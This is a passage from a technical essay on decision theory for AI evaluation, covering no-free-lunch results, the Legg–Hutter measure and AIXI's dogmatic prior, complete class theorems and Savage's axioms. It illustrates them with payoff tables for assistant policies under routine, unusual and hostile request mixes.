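For any input the algorithm has not seen, exactly half of the labellings that agree with the training data give it the first label and half give it the second. Whatever the algorithm guesses, it is therefore right for half of these labellings. This holds for each unseen input and each set of training data, so it also holds on average.

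Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone who predicts each morning whether her oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of good and bad breakfasts, and 128 methods of predicting each breakfast from the earlier ones. Each method makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three sequences, two mistakes on three sequences, and three mistakes on one sequence. Averaged over the eight sequences, a person who expects tomorrow's breakfast to be like today's therefore does as well as one who expects the opposite.

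The result does not necessarily hold for other measures of error. It also applies only to error on unseen inputs, whereas most of learning theory includes inputs already seen. The distribution does not have to be exactly uniform, since some others with enough symmetry give the same tie, but many do not. The three-scenario table lacks this symmetry, so its policies have different averages even with equal weights.

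### Why learners still differ in practice

Giving all labellings equal weight implies that past examples carry no information about new ones, even though it looks like a neutral assumption. Under this assumption, however many tasty breakfasts someone has had, the chance that the next one will be tasty is still one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it is neither surprising nor very significant that all learners are equally good when learning is impossible.

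Wolpert uses the uniform distribution to derive statements about other distributions, and does not claim that real problems follow it. For search problems, he shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well two lists of numbers match, one describing the algorithm's behavior on each problem and the other giving each problem's probability. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must lose to it by the same total amount on the rest, so it is better in practice only if the problems where it wins are common enough.

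Wolpert adds that denying uniformity does not help anyone choose an algorithm. Cross-validation, the standard method, picks the algorithm that does best on data held back from training, but one could instead pick the algorithm that does worst. Nearly every scientist relies on some assumption about the world that makes the usual method better, but Wolpert knows of no formal statement of it. The algorithms also tie in his version of the theorem that averages over all possible priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the unsupported assumption from tasks to priors, because he now has to justify treating all priors alike.

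There is strong evidence that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Almost all random labellings are incompressible, which means that no program much shorter than the list of labels can reproduce it. For 1,000 random binary labels, the chance that some program saves at least 100 bits is less than one in $10^{29}$. Yet in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed the labels of several real datasets far below their original size by using trained neural networks as part of the code.

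They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. These networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the data had no spatial structure. One learner can therefore do well across quite different fields if the problems in them all tend to have simple patterns.

People tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so this evidence is weaker for problems that nobody has recorded. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish their claim from the question of how a trained model performs on adversarial inputs. A hostile user looks for the cases where an assistant fails, and the simplicity of ordinary data gives little protection against such a search.

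A weaker conclusion holds without assuming a uniform distribution. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. This rules out a universally best learner, but one learner can still be better than another on the tasks people actually have.

### Weights that favour simple environments

If real problems tend to be simple, an evaluator could build this into the prior. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines a single score for how well an agent performs across all computable environments. They could not use equal weights, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many separate environments. The Legg–Hutter measure is

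$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi},$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, which cannot exceed 1. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. After the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, most people expect 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simpler patterns.

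A very complex environment gets a low weight even if it is easy, for example because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The weights reflect how plausible an environment is before the agent has seen anything.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) generalises the Legg–Hutter measure to any set of nonnegative weights, which shows that the Legg–Hutter score is an expected payoff with one particular choice of weights. This choice greatly affects the score. Under the Legg–Hutter weights, a gain of 0.001 in an environment with a 10-bit program counts for slightly more than going from total failure to complete success in an environment with a 20-bit program.

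AIXI is defined as the ideal agent that maximises its expected payoff under such weights, so it gets the highest possible score. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) called the theory "parameter-free" and wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

But the complexity $K(\mu)$ depends on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter pick one machine, on the grounds that changing it alters complexity by at most a constant. However, complexity appears in the exponent of the weight, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

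This does little harm to an agent that only predicts a fixed sequence. Its predictions don't affect the sequence, so the agent can learn from its errors, and using a different machine adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it chooses, and bad weights may stop it from ever choosing the actions that would correct it.

### The dogmatic prior

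Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with what they call the dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy $\pi$, such as one that always does nothing, and an ordinary universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment. They then define a new environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent departs from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever.

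The dogmatic prior mixes this punishing environment with the ordinary prior in a ratio of 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the punishing environment has about 91 per cent of the weight. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so the dogmatic prior is also a universal prior.

An agent that maximises its expected payoff under the dogmatic prior starts by assigning 91 per cent probability to the punishing environment. While it follows $\pi$, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it observes, so the 91 per cent does not change.

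At each step it compares the value of obeying $\pi$ with that of trying something else. If it obeys, it expects what the ordinary prior predicts for $\pi$. If it disobeys, it expects 0 with a weight of 91 per cent and at most 1 with the remaining 9 per cent. So whenever the ordinary prior predicts more than $\varepsilon$ for $\pi$,

$$\text{value of obeying}>\varepsilon>\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\ge\text{value of disobeying}.$$

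The agent keeps doing nothing as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.1, even if another action would earn far more. This choice is optimal under the agent's own prior.

The same method undermines the Legg–Hutter measure. AIXI built with a suitable dogmatic prior but scored with the original weights can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score any policy can get. Leike and Hutter also keep AIXI fixed and change the scoring weights, putting nearly all the weight on an environment where the reward is always 0 if the agent's first action is AIXI's and always 1 otherwise. AIXI then scores almost 0, while a policy that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

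For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which that policy scores almost as high as possible. For agents with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which all policies score exactly the same, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes his 2009 result that one can choose the reference machine to suit any given environment. One possible remedy he mentions is to use the machine with the fewest internal states. Another is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can run each other's programs after only a short translation.

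Leike and Hutter calculate that, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, a machine that yields the dogmatic prior needs at most 4 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translating in the other direction requires a description of $\pi$, which takes few bits if $\pi$ is simple. A limit on translation length would therefore not reliably exclude dogmatic priors, and someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

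An evaluator could sensibly reject the dogmatic prior, since she has no reason to think that every departure from an arbitrary policy is punished. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind their examples unnatural. But rejecting those machines requires a judgement about which environments are plausible, which the formula was supposed to supply. Even if evaluators agreed on a machine, the measure would be hard to use. Legg and Joel Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that it is only a theoretical definition and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

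### How much a wrong prior can cost

These examples involve extreme changes of prior. For moderate ones, a simple bound limits the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is

$$d(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s}|p(s)-q(s)|,$$

which is the share of requests one would have to move between scenarios to turn one mix into the other. Let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest payoffs of a policy $\pi$. Since $p$ and $q$ both add up to 1, subtracting $m$ from every payoff does not affect the difference between the two averages:

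$$U_p(\pi)-U_q(\pi)=\sum_s\bigl(p(s)-q(s)\bigr)\bigl(u(\pi,s)-m\bigr).$$

Leaving out the scenarios where $p(s)<q(s)$ can only make the sum larger. In the remaining terms, $u(\pi,s)-m$ is at most $M-m$, and the differences $p(s)-q(s)$ add up to $d(p,q)$. The same argument works with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, so

$$|U_p(\pi)-U_q(\pi)|\le(M-m)\,d(p,q).$$

Between the 80/15/5 and 20/30/50 mixes, the routine share falls by 60 points and the other two rise by 15 and 45, so the distance is 0.6. The Specialist's payoffs range from 0 to 10, so its average can change by at most 6. It falls by 5.4, from 8.6 to 3.2. The Generalist's payoffs range only from 3 to 7, so its average can change by at most 2.4, and it changes by 1.95. The Cautious policy scores 4 on every type of task, so no error in the prior can affect its average.

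The same reasoning shows how wrong the prior can be before it leads to the wrong choice. The Specialist's advantage over the Generalist is 3 points on routine requests, −2 on unusual ones and −3 on hostile ones, a range of 6. Its lead under the 80/15/5 mix is 1.95. The Specialist therefore stays ahead of the Generalist if the true mix is less than $1.95/6=0.325$ away, and the other three policies need a larger shift to overtake it. In the earlier example of incomplete logs, a hidden tenth of the traffic can move the mix by at most 0.1, well within this limit, but a hidden half can move it by up to 0.5, which exceeds the limit.

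This bound concerns a policy that is already fixed. A wrong prior can do more harm if an agent also uses it to choose its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues study Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. Over $H$ steps, they show that a wrong prior changes its total expected reward by at most

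$$2H^2\,B\,d(p,q),$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. For the least favourable priors, no bound can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With $B=1$ and a distance of 0.01, the possible loss over 10 steps is at most 2 out of a total gap of 10. By 50 steps the bound has reached 50, which is the whole gap, so it no longer guarantees anything.

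### When use can repair the prior

Experience often corrects a wrong prior. Ortega and Braun explain that if the true environment is among those an agent considers, the agent's predictions approach the truth as observations accumulate. This holds even if the agent initially gave the true environment a very small probability. But an agent that accurately predicts the results of the actions it takes may still act badly, because it may learn nothing about the alternatives.

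Hutter found a condition under which the actions improve too. If a single policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment under consideration, then so does the Bayes policy's, for any prior that gives each environment positive weight. Environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes can meet this condition.

The class of all computable environments does not meet Hutter's condition. In one of them, going left on the first action leads to permanent success and going right leads to permanent failure. In another the effects are reversed, so no policy can do well in both. Even where the condition holds, Hutter's guarantee for an environment with weight $w$ contains the factor $1/w$, so it may be uninformative for a very long time if the prior assigns the true environment a low weight.

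*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives a simpler example of lasting harm. In each of $T$ rounds, an agent chooses between safe options, whose average reward is 1/2, and risky ones, some of which may average 3/4. Its prior gives each risky option only a $1/T^2$ probability of being the better kind, which is one in a million when $T=1000$. An agent that uses Thompson sampling with this prior will probably never try a risky option in all 1,000 rounds. If one of them does average 3/4, the agent misses an average reward of 1/4 per round and receives no data that would reveal the mistake.

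Making the agent explore more is one remedy, but it can lead to results that few developers would accept from a deployed assistant. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent with added exploration that does well on average in the long run whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it must take actions that it has good reason to expect will be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also count as doing well after falling into a trap, because no action there can improve its low rewards.

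A developer who only wants to know the mix of requests is in a better position, because she can count them whichever policy she runs. She may still miss rare types. If one request in 10,000 is of a certain type, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. When payoffs are scored from 0 to 10, missing that type hardly matters, because it can change the average payoff by at most 0.001.

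The choice of task distribution matters a lot when the stakes are high. Suppose one rare type of request would make the Specialist cause a disaster worth −100,000 points, while the Generalist would handle it safely. The Specialist's lead of 1.95 points disappears if more than about one request in 51,000 is of this type. To be 95 per cent confident that the type is rarer than this, the developer would need to observe about 150,000 independent requests and find none of that type.

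New tasks are harder still, because no sample of past requests contains them. If the prior gives them zero probability, updating by Bayes' rule can never raise it. Manski and Tetenov note that a ranking by average loss is unaffected by losses in states with zero weight, so a policy could fail completely on such a task without dropping in the ranking. The developer can reserve some probability for "something new", but she still has to guess how common it will be and how well each policy will handle it.

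The choice of policy may also change the task mix. Suppose hostile users go wherever attacks succeed, so that the Specialist would attract a 20/30/50 mix while the Generalist keeps its 80/15/5. The Specialist would then average 3.2 and the Generalist 6.65. A developer who had run only the Generalist would have accurate logs of the 80/15/5 mix and would predict from them that the Specialist would average 8.6.

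## Why admissible policies correspond to priors

The admissible policies are almost the same as those that maximize expected payoff under some prior, even though admissibility uses no probabilities. Two statements hold if there are finitely many scenarios and the developer may use mixtures of policies.

1. A policy with the highest expected payoff under a prior that gives every scenario positive weight is admissible.
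2. Every admissible policy has the highest expected payoff under some prior.

Statisticians call results of this kind complete class theorems. A class of policies is complete if every policy outside it is dominated by some policy inside it. Wald showed in 1947 that, under weak conditions, the class of Bayes policies for all possible priors is "essentially complete", meaning that for any other policy, some Bayes policy does at least as well in every scenario. A developer who cares only about payoffs in the listed scenarios therefore loses nothing by searching only among Bayes policies.

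### The two proofs

The first statement takes one line. Suppose $\pi$ has the highest expected payoff under a prior $p$ with no zero weights, and suppose some policy $\pi'$ dominates it. Then

$$U_p(\pi')-U_p(\pi)=\sum_s p(s)\,\bigl(u(\pi',s)-u(\pi,s)\bigr)>0,$$

because no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive. So $\pi'$ has a higher expected payoff than $\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

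The second statement is easiest to see in a plot of just two scenarios, the routine and hostile columns of the payoff table. Each policy is a point, with its routine payoff on the horizontal axis and its hostile payoff on the vertical axis. The Specialist is at (10, 0), the Generalist at (7, 3) and the Cautious policy at (4, 4). Mixtures of policies fill in the lines between the points and the area they enclose, so the attainable payoffs form a solid polygon.

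Any point above an admissible point, to its right, or both would be an improvement, so the polygon contains no such points. For the Generalist's admissible point, these improvements fill a quarter of the plane with its corner at (7, 3). The polygon and the quarter-plane are both convex and meet only at that corner, so a straight line through the corner can separate them. This is the supporting line. With three scenarios it becomes a plane, and the general term for any number of scenarios is a supporting hyperplane.

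The line cannot slope upwards to the right, since it would then cut into the quarter-plane. Its equation can therefore be written as $p_1x+p_2y=c$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. These weights form a prior, and $p_1x+p_2y$ is the expected payoff of the policy at $(x,y)$. Every attainable point lies on or below the line, so no policy has a higher expected payoff than the Generalist. For example, with weights of 1/3 for routine requests and 2/3 for hostile ones, the expected payoff is 4.33 for the Generalist, 4 for the Cautious policy and 3.33 for the Specialist. Polson and Zantedeschi prove the general case in the same way, with losses in place of payoffs.

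Several lines usually fit at a corner, so the construction gives a range of priors for one policy. At the Generalist's corner, the line can tilt until it runs along the edge towards the Specialist, where the routine share is 50 per cent, or along the edge towards the Cautious policy, where it is 25 per cent.

### Which priors fit the five policies

With all three columns, the Generalist has the highest average under equal weights. Equal weights are all positive, so the Generalist is admissible by the first statement.

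Comparing the averages two at a time gives the full set of priors for each policy.

| Policy | Highest expected payoff when |
|---|---|
| Specialist | $5p_{\text{routine}}\ge 2+p_{\text{hostile}}$ |
| Generalist | $5p_{\text{routine}}\le 2+p_{\text{hostile}}$ and $3p_{\text{hostile}}\le 2+p_{\text{routine}}$ |
| Cautious | $3p_{\text{hostile}}\ge 2+p_{\text{routine}}$ |
| Compromise | never |
| Laggard | never |

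The Specialist has the highest expected payoff only if routine tasks make up at least 40 to 50 per cent of the mix, and the Cautious policy only if hostile tasks make up at least 67 to 75 per cent. The exact thresholds depend on how the remaining tasks divide.

On a border between two of these sets, two policies tie with each other and with every mixture of the two. If the mix is 45 per cent routine, 30 per cent unusual and 25 per cent hostile, the Specialist and the Generalist both average 5.7, and so does a policy that chooses between them by coin toss. All of these are admissible, and this prior cannot be used to choose among them. The Specialist's set and the Cautious policy's set have no common border, because the Specialist is best only when the hostile share is at most one half, and the Cautious policy only when it is at least two thirds. No prior therefore makes a mixture of these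 two best, which is why the Generalist could dominate an even mixture of them.

The Compromise does not maximise expected payoff under any prior. The average of the Specialist's and the Generalist's payoffs beats it by 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in the three scenarios, so under any prior at least one of the two must beat it by 0.5 or more. It comes closest when 40 per cent of requests are routine and 60 per cent unusual, where it averages 5.9 and both of the others average 6.4. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a starker example with two scenarios. One action has a payoff of 2 in both scenarios, a second has payoffs of 1 and 10, and a third has payoffs of 10 and 1. Under any prior, the second or the third has an expected payoff of at least 5.5, so nobody who maximises expected payoff would choose the first.

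If the developer may not use mixtures, the Compromise is admissible and the second statement is false. The attainable payoffs in the drawing are then five separate points instead of a solid polygon, and a point can lie in a dent between two others, where no straight line reaches it.

### Weights of zero

The first statement requires positive weights because payoffs in a scenario with zero weight do not affect the expected payoff. If the developer withdraws the Cautious policy and assumes that every request will be hostile, the Generalist and the Laggard tie for the highest expected payoff, at 3 each. The Laggard is then a Bayes policy for this prior, although the Generalist dominates it. The Generalist's lead equals the combined weight of routine and unusual requests, so any positive weight on either breaks the tie. A combined weight of 1 per cent, for example, gives a lead of 0.01.

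If only one policy has the highest expected payoff, it is admissible even when some weights are zero, because any policy that dominated it would have an expected payoff at least as high. For example, the Cautious policy, now back in the table, is the only best choice when every request is hostile, so it is admissible.

The weights in the second statement cannot always all be positive. Demski at first thought the hyperplane argument showed that they could, but a reader called jessicata gave a counterexample in the comments on his essay. A forecaster gives a probability that a coin will land heads and loses the squared distance from the outcome. Always forecasting 0 is admissible, because no other forecast does as well if the coin lands tails. But if heads has any positive probability $q$, forecasting $q$ has a lower expected loss than forecasting 0, so forecasting 0 is optimal only under the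 prior that rules out heads. Demski accepted the correction, though he suspected that positive weights might always exist when there are finitely many actions.

When there are finitely many scenarios and the available policies are all the mixtures of finitely many policies, a textbook theorem shows that every admissible policy is best under some prior with no zero weights. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) uses this theorem as a step in its own proof. For example, if the forecaster can choose only from 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, forecasting 0 is best whenever the probability of heads, $q$, is at most 0.05. With steps of 0.01, it is best up to 0.005. This range shrinks with the steps, and when every forecast is available, only $q=0$ is left. Geometrically, the supporting line can tilt at a corner but not at the highest point of a smooth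 curve that levels off there.

### Infinitely many scenarios

If scenarios vary continuously, like the bias of a coin, no prior can give each one positive weight. Polson and Zantedeschi show that the first statement still holds if the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of scenarios and payoffs change continuously with the scenario. A rival that is better in one scenario is then also better in a small neighbourhood around it, which raises its average payoff.

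*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) points out that the second statement can fail even when finitely many real numbers describe each scenario. A standard example is Stein's estimation problem with a single quantity, where reporting the measurement unchanged is admissible but no prior makes it best. Under a normal prior centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$, the best estimate is the measurement multiplied by $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. If $\tau^2$ is 99, the factor is 0.99. The factor approaches 1 as the prior spreads out but never reaches it, so reporting the measurement unchanged is only a limit of Bayes policies.

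Such a limit can still prove admissibility, through a method named after the statistician Colin Blyth. The obvious rule has an expected squared error of 1 for every true value, and the Bayes rule averages $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$ over the prior, so no rule can improve on the obvious one by more than $1/(1+\tau^2)$ on average. Suppose another rule dominated the obvious one. By continuity, it would be better over an interval, say by 0.01 over an interval of length 1. For large $\tau$, the prior gives this interval a weight of about $0.4/\tau$, so the average improvement would be at least $0.004/\tau$. Once $\tau$ exceeds about 250, this is more than the largest possible improvement, so no such rule can exist.

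With three quantities, the largest possible gain still shrinks like $1/\tau^2$, but the weight of any fixed region shrinks like $1/\tau^3$, so the argument no longer produces a contradiction. No valid argument could, because the James–Stein estimator dominates the obvious rule in this case. The obvious rule is still a limit of Bayes policies, so expanding the class from Bayes policies to their limits admits some dominated policies.

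Duanmu and colleagues restore an exact match by using nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitesimals to the number system. These are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the set of policies includes all mixtures, a policy is admissible exactly when it has the highest expected payoff among ordinary policies under a prior that gives every scenario a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal. The result requires no continuity assumptions. They also show that a version of Blyth's method with these priors can prove the admissibility of every admissible policy.

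The coin forecaster shows how this works. Let heads have an infinitesimal probability $\varepsilon$. A forecast of $f$ then has an expected loss of

$$\varepsilon(1-f)^2+(1-\varepsilon)f^2=\varepsilon+f(f-2\varepsilon).$$

For $f=0$ this is $\varepsilon$. For any ordinary positive $f$ it is larger, because $f$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$. Only a positive infinitesimal forecast could do better, and no ordinary policy makes one. So forecasting 0 is the best ordinary policy under a prior that gives heads an infinitesimal probability.

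The correspondence between admissible policies and priors helps little when admissibility rules out too few policies. Every policy is admissible over the class of all computable environments, so by this theorem every policy is best under some such prior, including the policy of always doing nothing. The dogmatic prior was an explicit example with ordinary weights.

### Policies that learn as they go

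A policy fixes what the system does after every possible history, so the theorem covers agents that learn, but it does not describe how such an agent behaves from one step to the next. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe this behavior for a machine that acts for two people, Alice and Bob, who have different goals and different models of the world. A policy is Pareto-optimal here if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own model.

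Each person's model acts as one scenario. Critch and Russell show that a Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for a single combined problem, in which a weighted coin decides at the start which of the two models is true. The machine does not see the coin, but its observations are evidence about how it landed. If the weights start at $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the two models gave the observations so far probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, given the machine's actions, the weights become

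$$w_1'=\frac{w_1P_1}{w_1P_1+w_2P_2},\qquad w_2'=\frac{w_2P_2}{w_1P_1+w_2P_2}.$$

Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and the first model gives the observation a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, which normalize to new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second observation with the same probabilities moves the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Both models still affect the machine's choices, but the one that predicted better now has more influence.

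A developer can use the same rule when she is unsure whether her traffic will follow the 80/15/5 mix or the 20/30/50 mix. These two mixes are the scenarios. She sees one request before deciding whether to run the Specialist or the Generalist on the rest, and each payoff is an average over those later requests.

| Policy | Under 80/15/5 | Under 20/30/50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialist always | 8.6 | 3.2 |
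| Generalist always | 6.65 | 4.7 |
| Specialist with probability 0.8 | 8.21 | 3.5 |
| Specialist only if the first request is routine | 8.21 | 4.4 |

The last policy dominates the random one, which runs the Specialist just as often under the first mix but does so regardless of the request. If the two mixes start with equal weights, the first mix has a weight of 0.8 after a routine request, 0.33 after an unusual one and 0.09 after a hostile one. The Specialist has the higher average only when this weight is above about 0.43, so choosing the higher average means running the Specialist only after a routine request, which is exactly the last policy.

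In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. A robot that always splits the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$. A robot that keeps the weights fixed cannot achieve this for both, because it divides the cake the same way whatever its colour, except where ties leave it free to choose.

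The shift in weight settles a bet between Alice and Bob on the cake's colour. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and may want to renegotiate, so the plan works only if both people keep to it after they learn the colour. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, they would assign the same probability to every observation, and the weights would never change. This special case is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that a group should maximise a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities.

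Critch and Russell allow zero weights and claim that every policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. That claim is slightly too strong. If all the weight is on Alice, a policy that needlessly harms Bob can tie for the highest weighted sum, as the Laggard did with the Generalist.

### Does the theorem favour expected payoff?

Demski thinks the complete class theorem is the best justification for Bayesian decision theory. Older arguments often rely on the possibility that an agent could be exploited. A Dutch book, for example, is a set of bets that an agent with inconsistent probabilities would accept and that loses money whatever happens. Demski objects that such arguments use imaginary bets to constrain real decisions. The complete class theorem instead shows that an agent whose policy fits no prior can switch to another policy that is at least as good in every scenario and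 better in at least one. Demski reports that Manski also wants decision theory to rest on actual results, but dismisses this argument along with the others.

The argument depends heavily on whether she accepts mixtures. If she has chosen the Compromise, she is offered a coin toss between the Specialist and the Generalist instead, and she might reasonably refuse if she has to toss once and deploy whichever policy wins. The theorem therefore gives a reason to average over scenarios only to people who already average over coin tosses. Demski recognises that this assumption is central. He proposes treating each result of the toss as part of the scenario, so that the theory need not start with probabilities for the coin, but he only sketches how the proof would go. Under this proposal, "hostile request, Specialist drawn" and "hostile request, Generalist drawn" are separate scenarios. The mixture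 does worse than the Compromise in the first, so it no longer dominates the Compromise, and ruling the Compromise out requires a further assumption about how coin tosses count.

Someone who accepts mixtures can still choose a policy without using a prior. In the comments, jessicata objected that the prior is "a rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure". Her example was Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains. If the three scenarios are treated as parties and gains are measured from zero, the products are 126 for the Generalist, 64 for the Cautious policy and 0 for the Specialist. The rule picks the Generalist without using any weights, and equal weights give the same choice. Demski replied that he basically agreed with her criticism.

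Kuzmics (2017) argues in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that no expected-utility theory allows and still always choose as if she were maximising expected utility. This holds even if she uses Wald's worst-case rule. In the table of five policies, that rule picks the Cautious policy, whose lowest payoff is 4. An observer could explain the choice by a prior of 10 per cent routine, 10 per cent unusual and 80 per cent hostile requests, although the developer never held that prior.

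Several choices together can distinguish the worst-case rule from a fixed prior. Suppose the developer adds 10 points to every policy's score on unusual and hostile requests. Under any fixed prior, every average rises by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. But the lowest payoff is now 10 for the Specialist, 7 for the Generalist and 4 for the Cautious policy, so the worst-case rule switches from the Cautious policy to the Specialist. Each of these choices is best under some prior, but no prior makes both best. Concluding that a rational person must have a single prior for all her decisions therefore requires conditions on how her choices fit together, such as Savage's.

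Whether a developer's choices fit a prior also depends on when she makes them. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider an investor who dislikes unknown probabilities. If she knows the price when she trades, she may refuse to buy or sell at any price within a wide interval, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. But if she must submit limit orders, which state in advance what she will do at each price, her behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an expected-utility maximiser. Under some priors, the price is itself evidence of what the asset is worth, so refusing to trade at many different prices can maximise expected utility. A developer who fixes a complete policy before release is in the position of the investor with limit orders. If she instead reconsiders after each observation, her choices may fit no prior.

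The weights in the theorem can represent things other than beliefs. Demski observes that the proof does not require the scenarios to be possible states of the world. If each column of the table stands for a person, the same hyperplane gives each person a weight that measures how much the group favours that person's interests. Alice and Bob's weights follow Bayes' rule, although they began as shares of influence over a robot. A developer might likewise accept the weights behind the Cautious policy because failures with hostile users would be especially costly to her company, even though she expects few such users.

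The theorem also does not identify the right prior. Demski says that it supports only the use of "some" prior and that further considerations have to narrow the choice. In a triangle representing all priors over the three scenarios, the Generalist is best in about 62 per cent of the area, the Specialist in 30 per cent and the Cautious policy in 8 per cent. The Generalist's larger share is not evidence in its favour, because treating equal areas as equally likely would itself be another unsupported prior.

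A developer can still use the correspondence to examine a choice she has already made. If she prefers the Cautious policy because of its expected payoff on these scores, she must believe that more than two thirds of requests will be hostile. If 5 per cent of the requests in her logs are hostile, either her scores understate the harm of failing on a hostile request or she has a reason for caution that expected payoff does not capture.

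## Whether an evaluator must settle on one distribution

The complete class theorem allows each of a developer's choices to fit a different prior, but Savage's conditions require a single prior to fit them all. If rationality requires these conditions, an evaluator who keeps a set of priors instead of picking one is making a mistake.

### Savage's conditions

Savage's theorem concerns preferences among acts, where an act fixes a payoff for every possible state of the world. As *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) puts it, someone who meets the conditions behaves as if she were maximising expected utility under a prior of her own. Three conditions do most of the work:

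- Completeness: for any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same payoff in some state, the size of that payoff doesn't affect how she ranks them.

A developer's probability that the next request is hostile can be derived from her preferences between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the request is hostile and the second if a spinning wheel stops in a marked sector. By completeness, she can compare the bets whatever fraction of the wheel is marked, and the fraction at which her preference switches is her probability. Transitivity keeps these comparisons consistent. The sure-thing principle lets her add the same winning outcome to both bets without changing their ranking, which is necessary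 for her probabilities to add up correctly.

*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) explains why this theorem is hard to turn into advice. A developer who meets the conditions already chooses as if she maximised expected payoff, so telling her to do so changes nothing. If she violates them, the theorem gives her no probabilities to calculate with. The only advice left is to obey the conditions, so each condition needs its own argument.

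Completeness is hard to defend when the evidence is thin. Suppose again that a developer's logs cover half of the traffic and follow the 80/15/5 mix. The Specialist then leads the Generalist by about 2.5 points if all the hidden requests are routine and trails by about 0.5 if they are all hostile. The developer may be unable to say which policy is better, which is different from judging them tied. If they were tied, adding 0.1 to all the Specialist's scores would make her prefer it. But the Specialist could still be anywhere from about 2.6 points ahead to 0.4 behind, so she would have almost as much reason to withhold judgement. Defenders of completeness can reply that she has to deploy something, and that her choice will show which policy she ranks higher. But it only shows which one she picked, and she might pick the other tomorrow without having changed her mind about anything.

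The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, which *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes as follows. Someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Offered A or B, she takes B. She then pays a small fee to swap B for C and another to swap C for A. She has paid two fees to end up with A, which she could have had for nothing at the start.

A rule that looks sensible for each pair of policies can still produce such a cycle. For example, a developer might compare policies two at a time and pick the one whose largest shortfall against the other is smaller.

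| Policy | Routine | Unusual | Hostile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 10 |

A can fall behind B by at most 6 points, while B can fall behind A by 10, so the evaluator picks A. For the same reason, she picks B over C and C over A. She could defend these choices by saying that a policy's value depends on what she gives up for it, and she could avoid the money pump by looking ahead and refusing the first swap. Pettigrew also points out that losing money in one specially designed sequence doesn't show that a rule performs badly overall.

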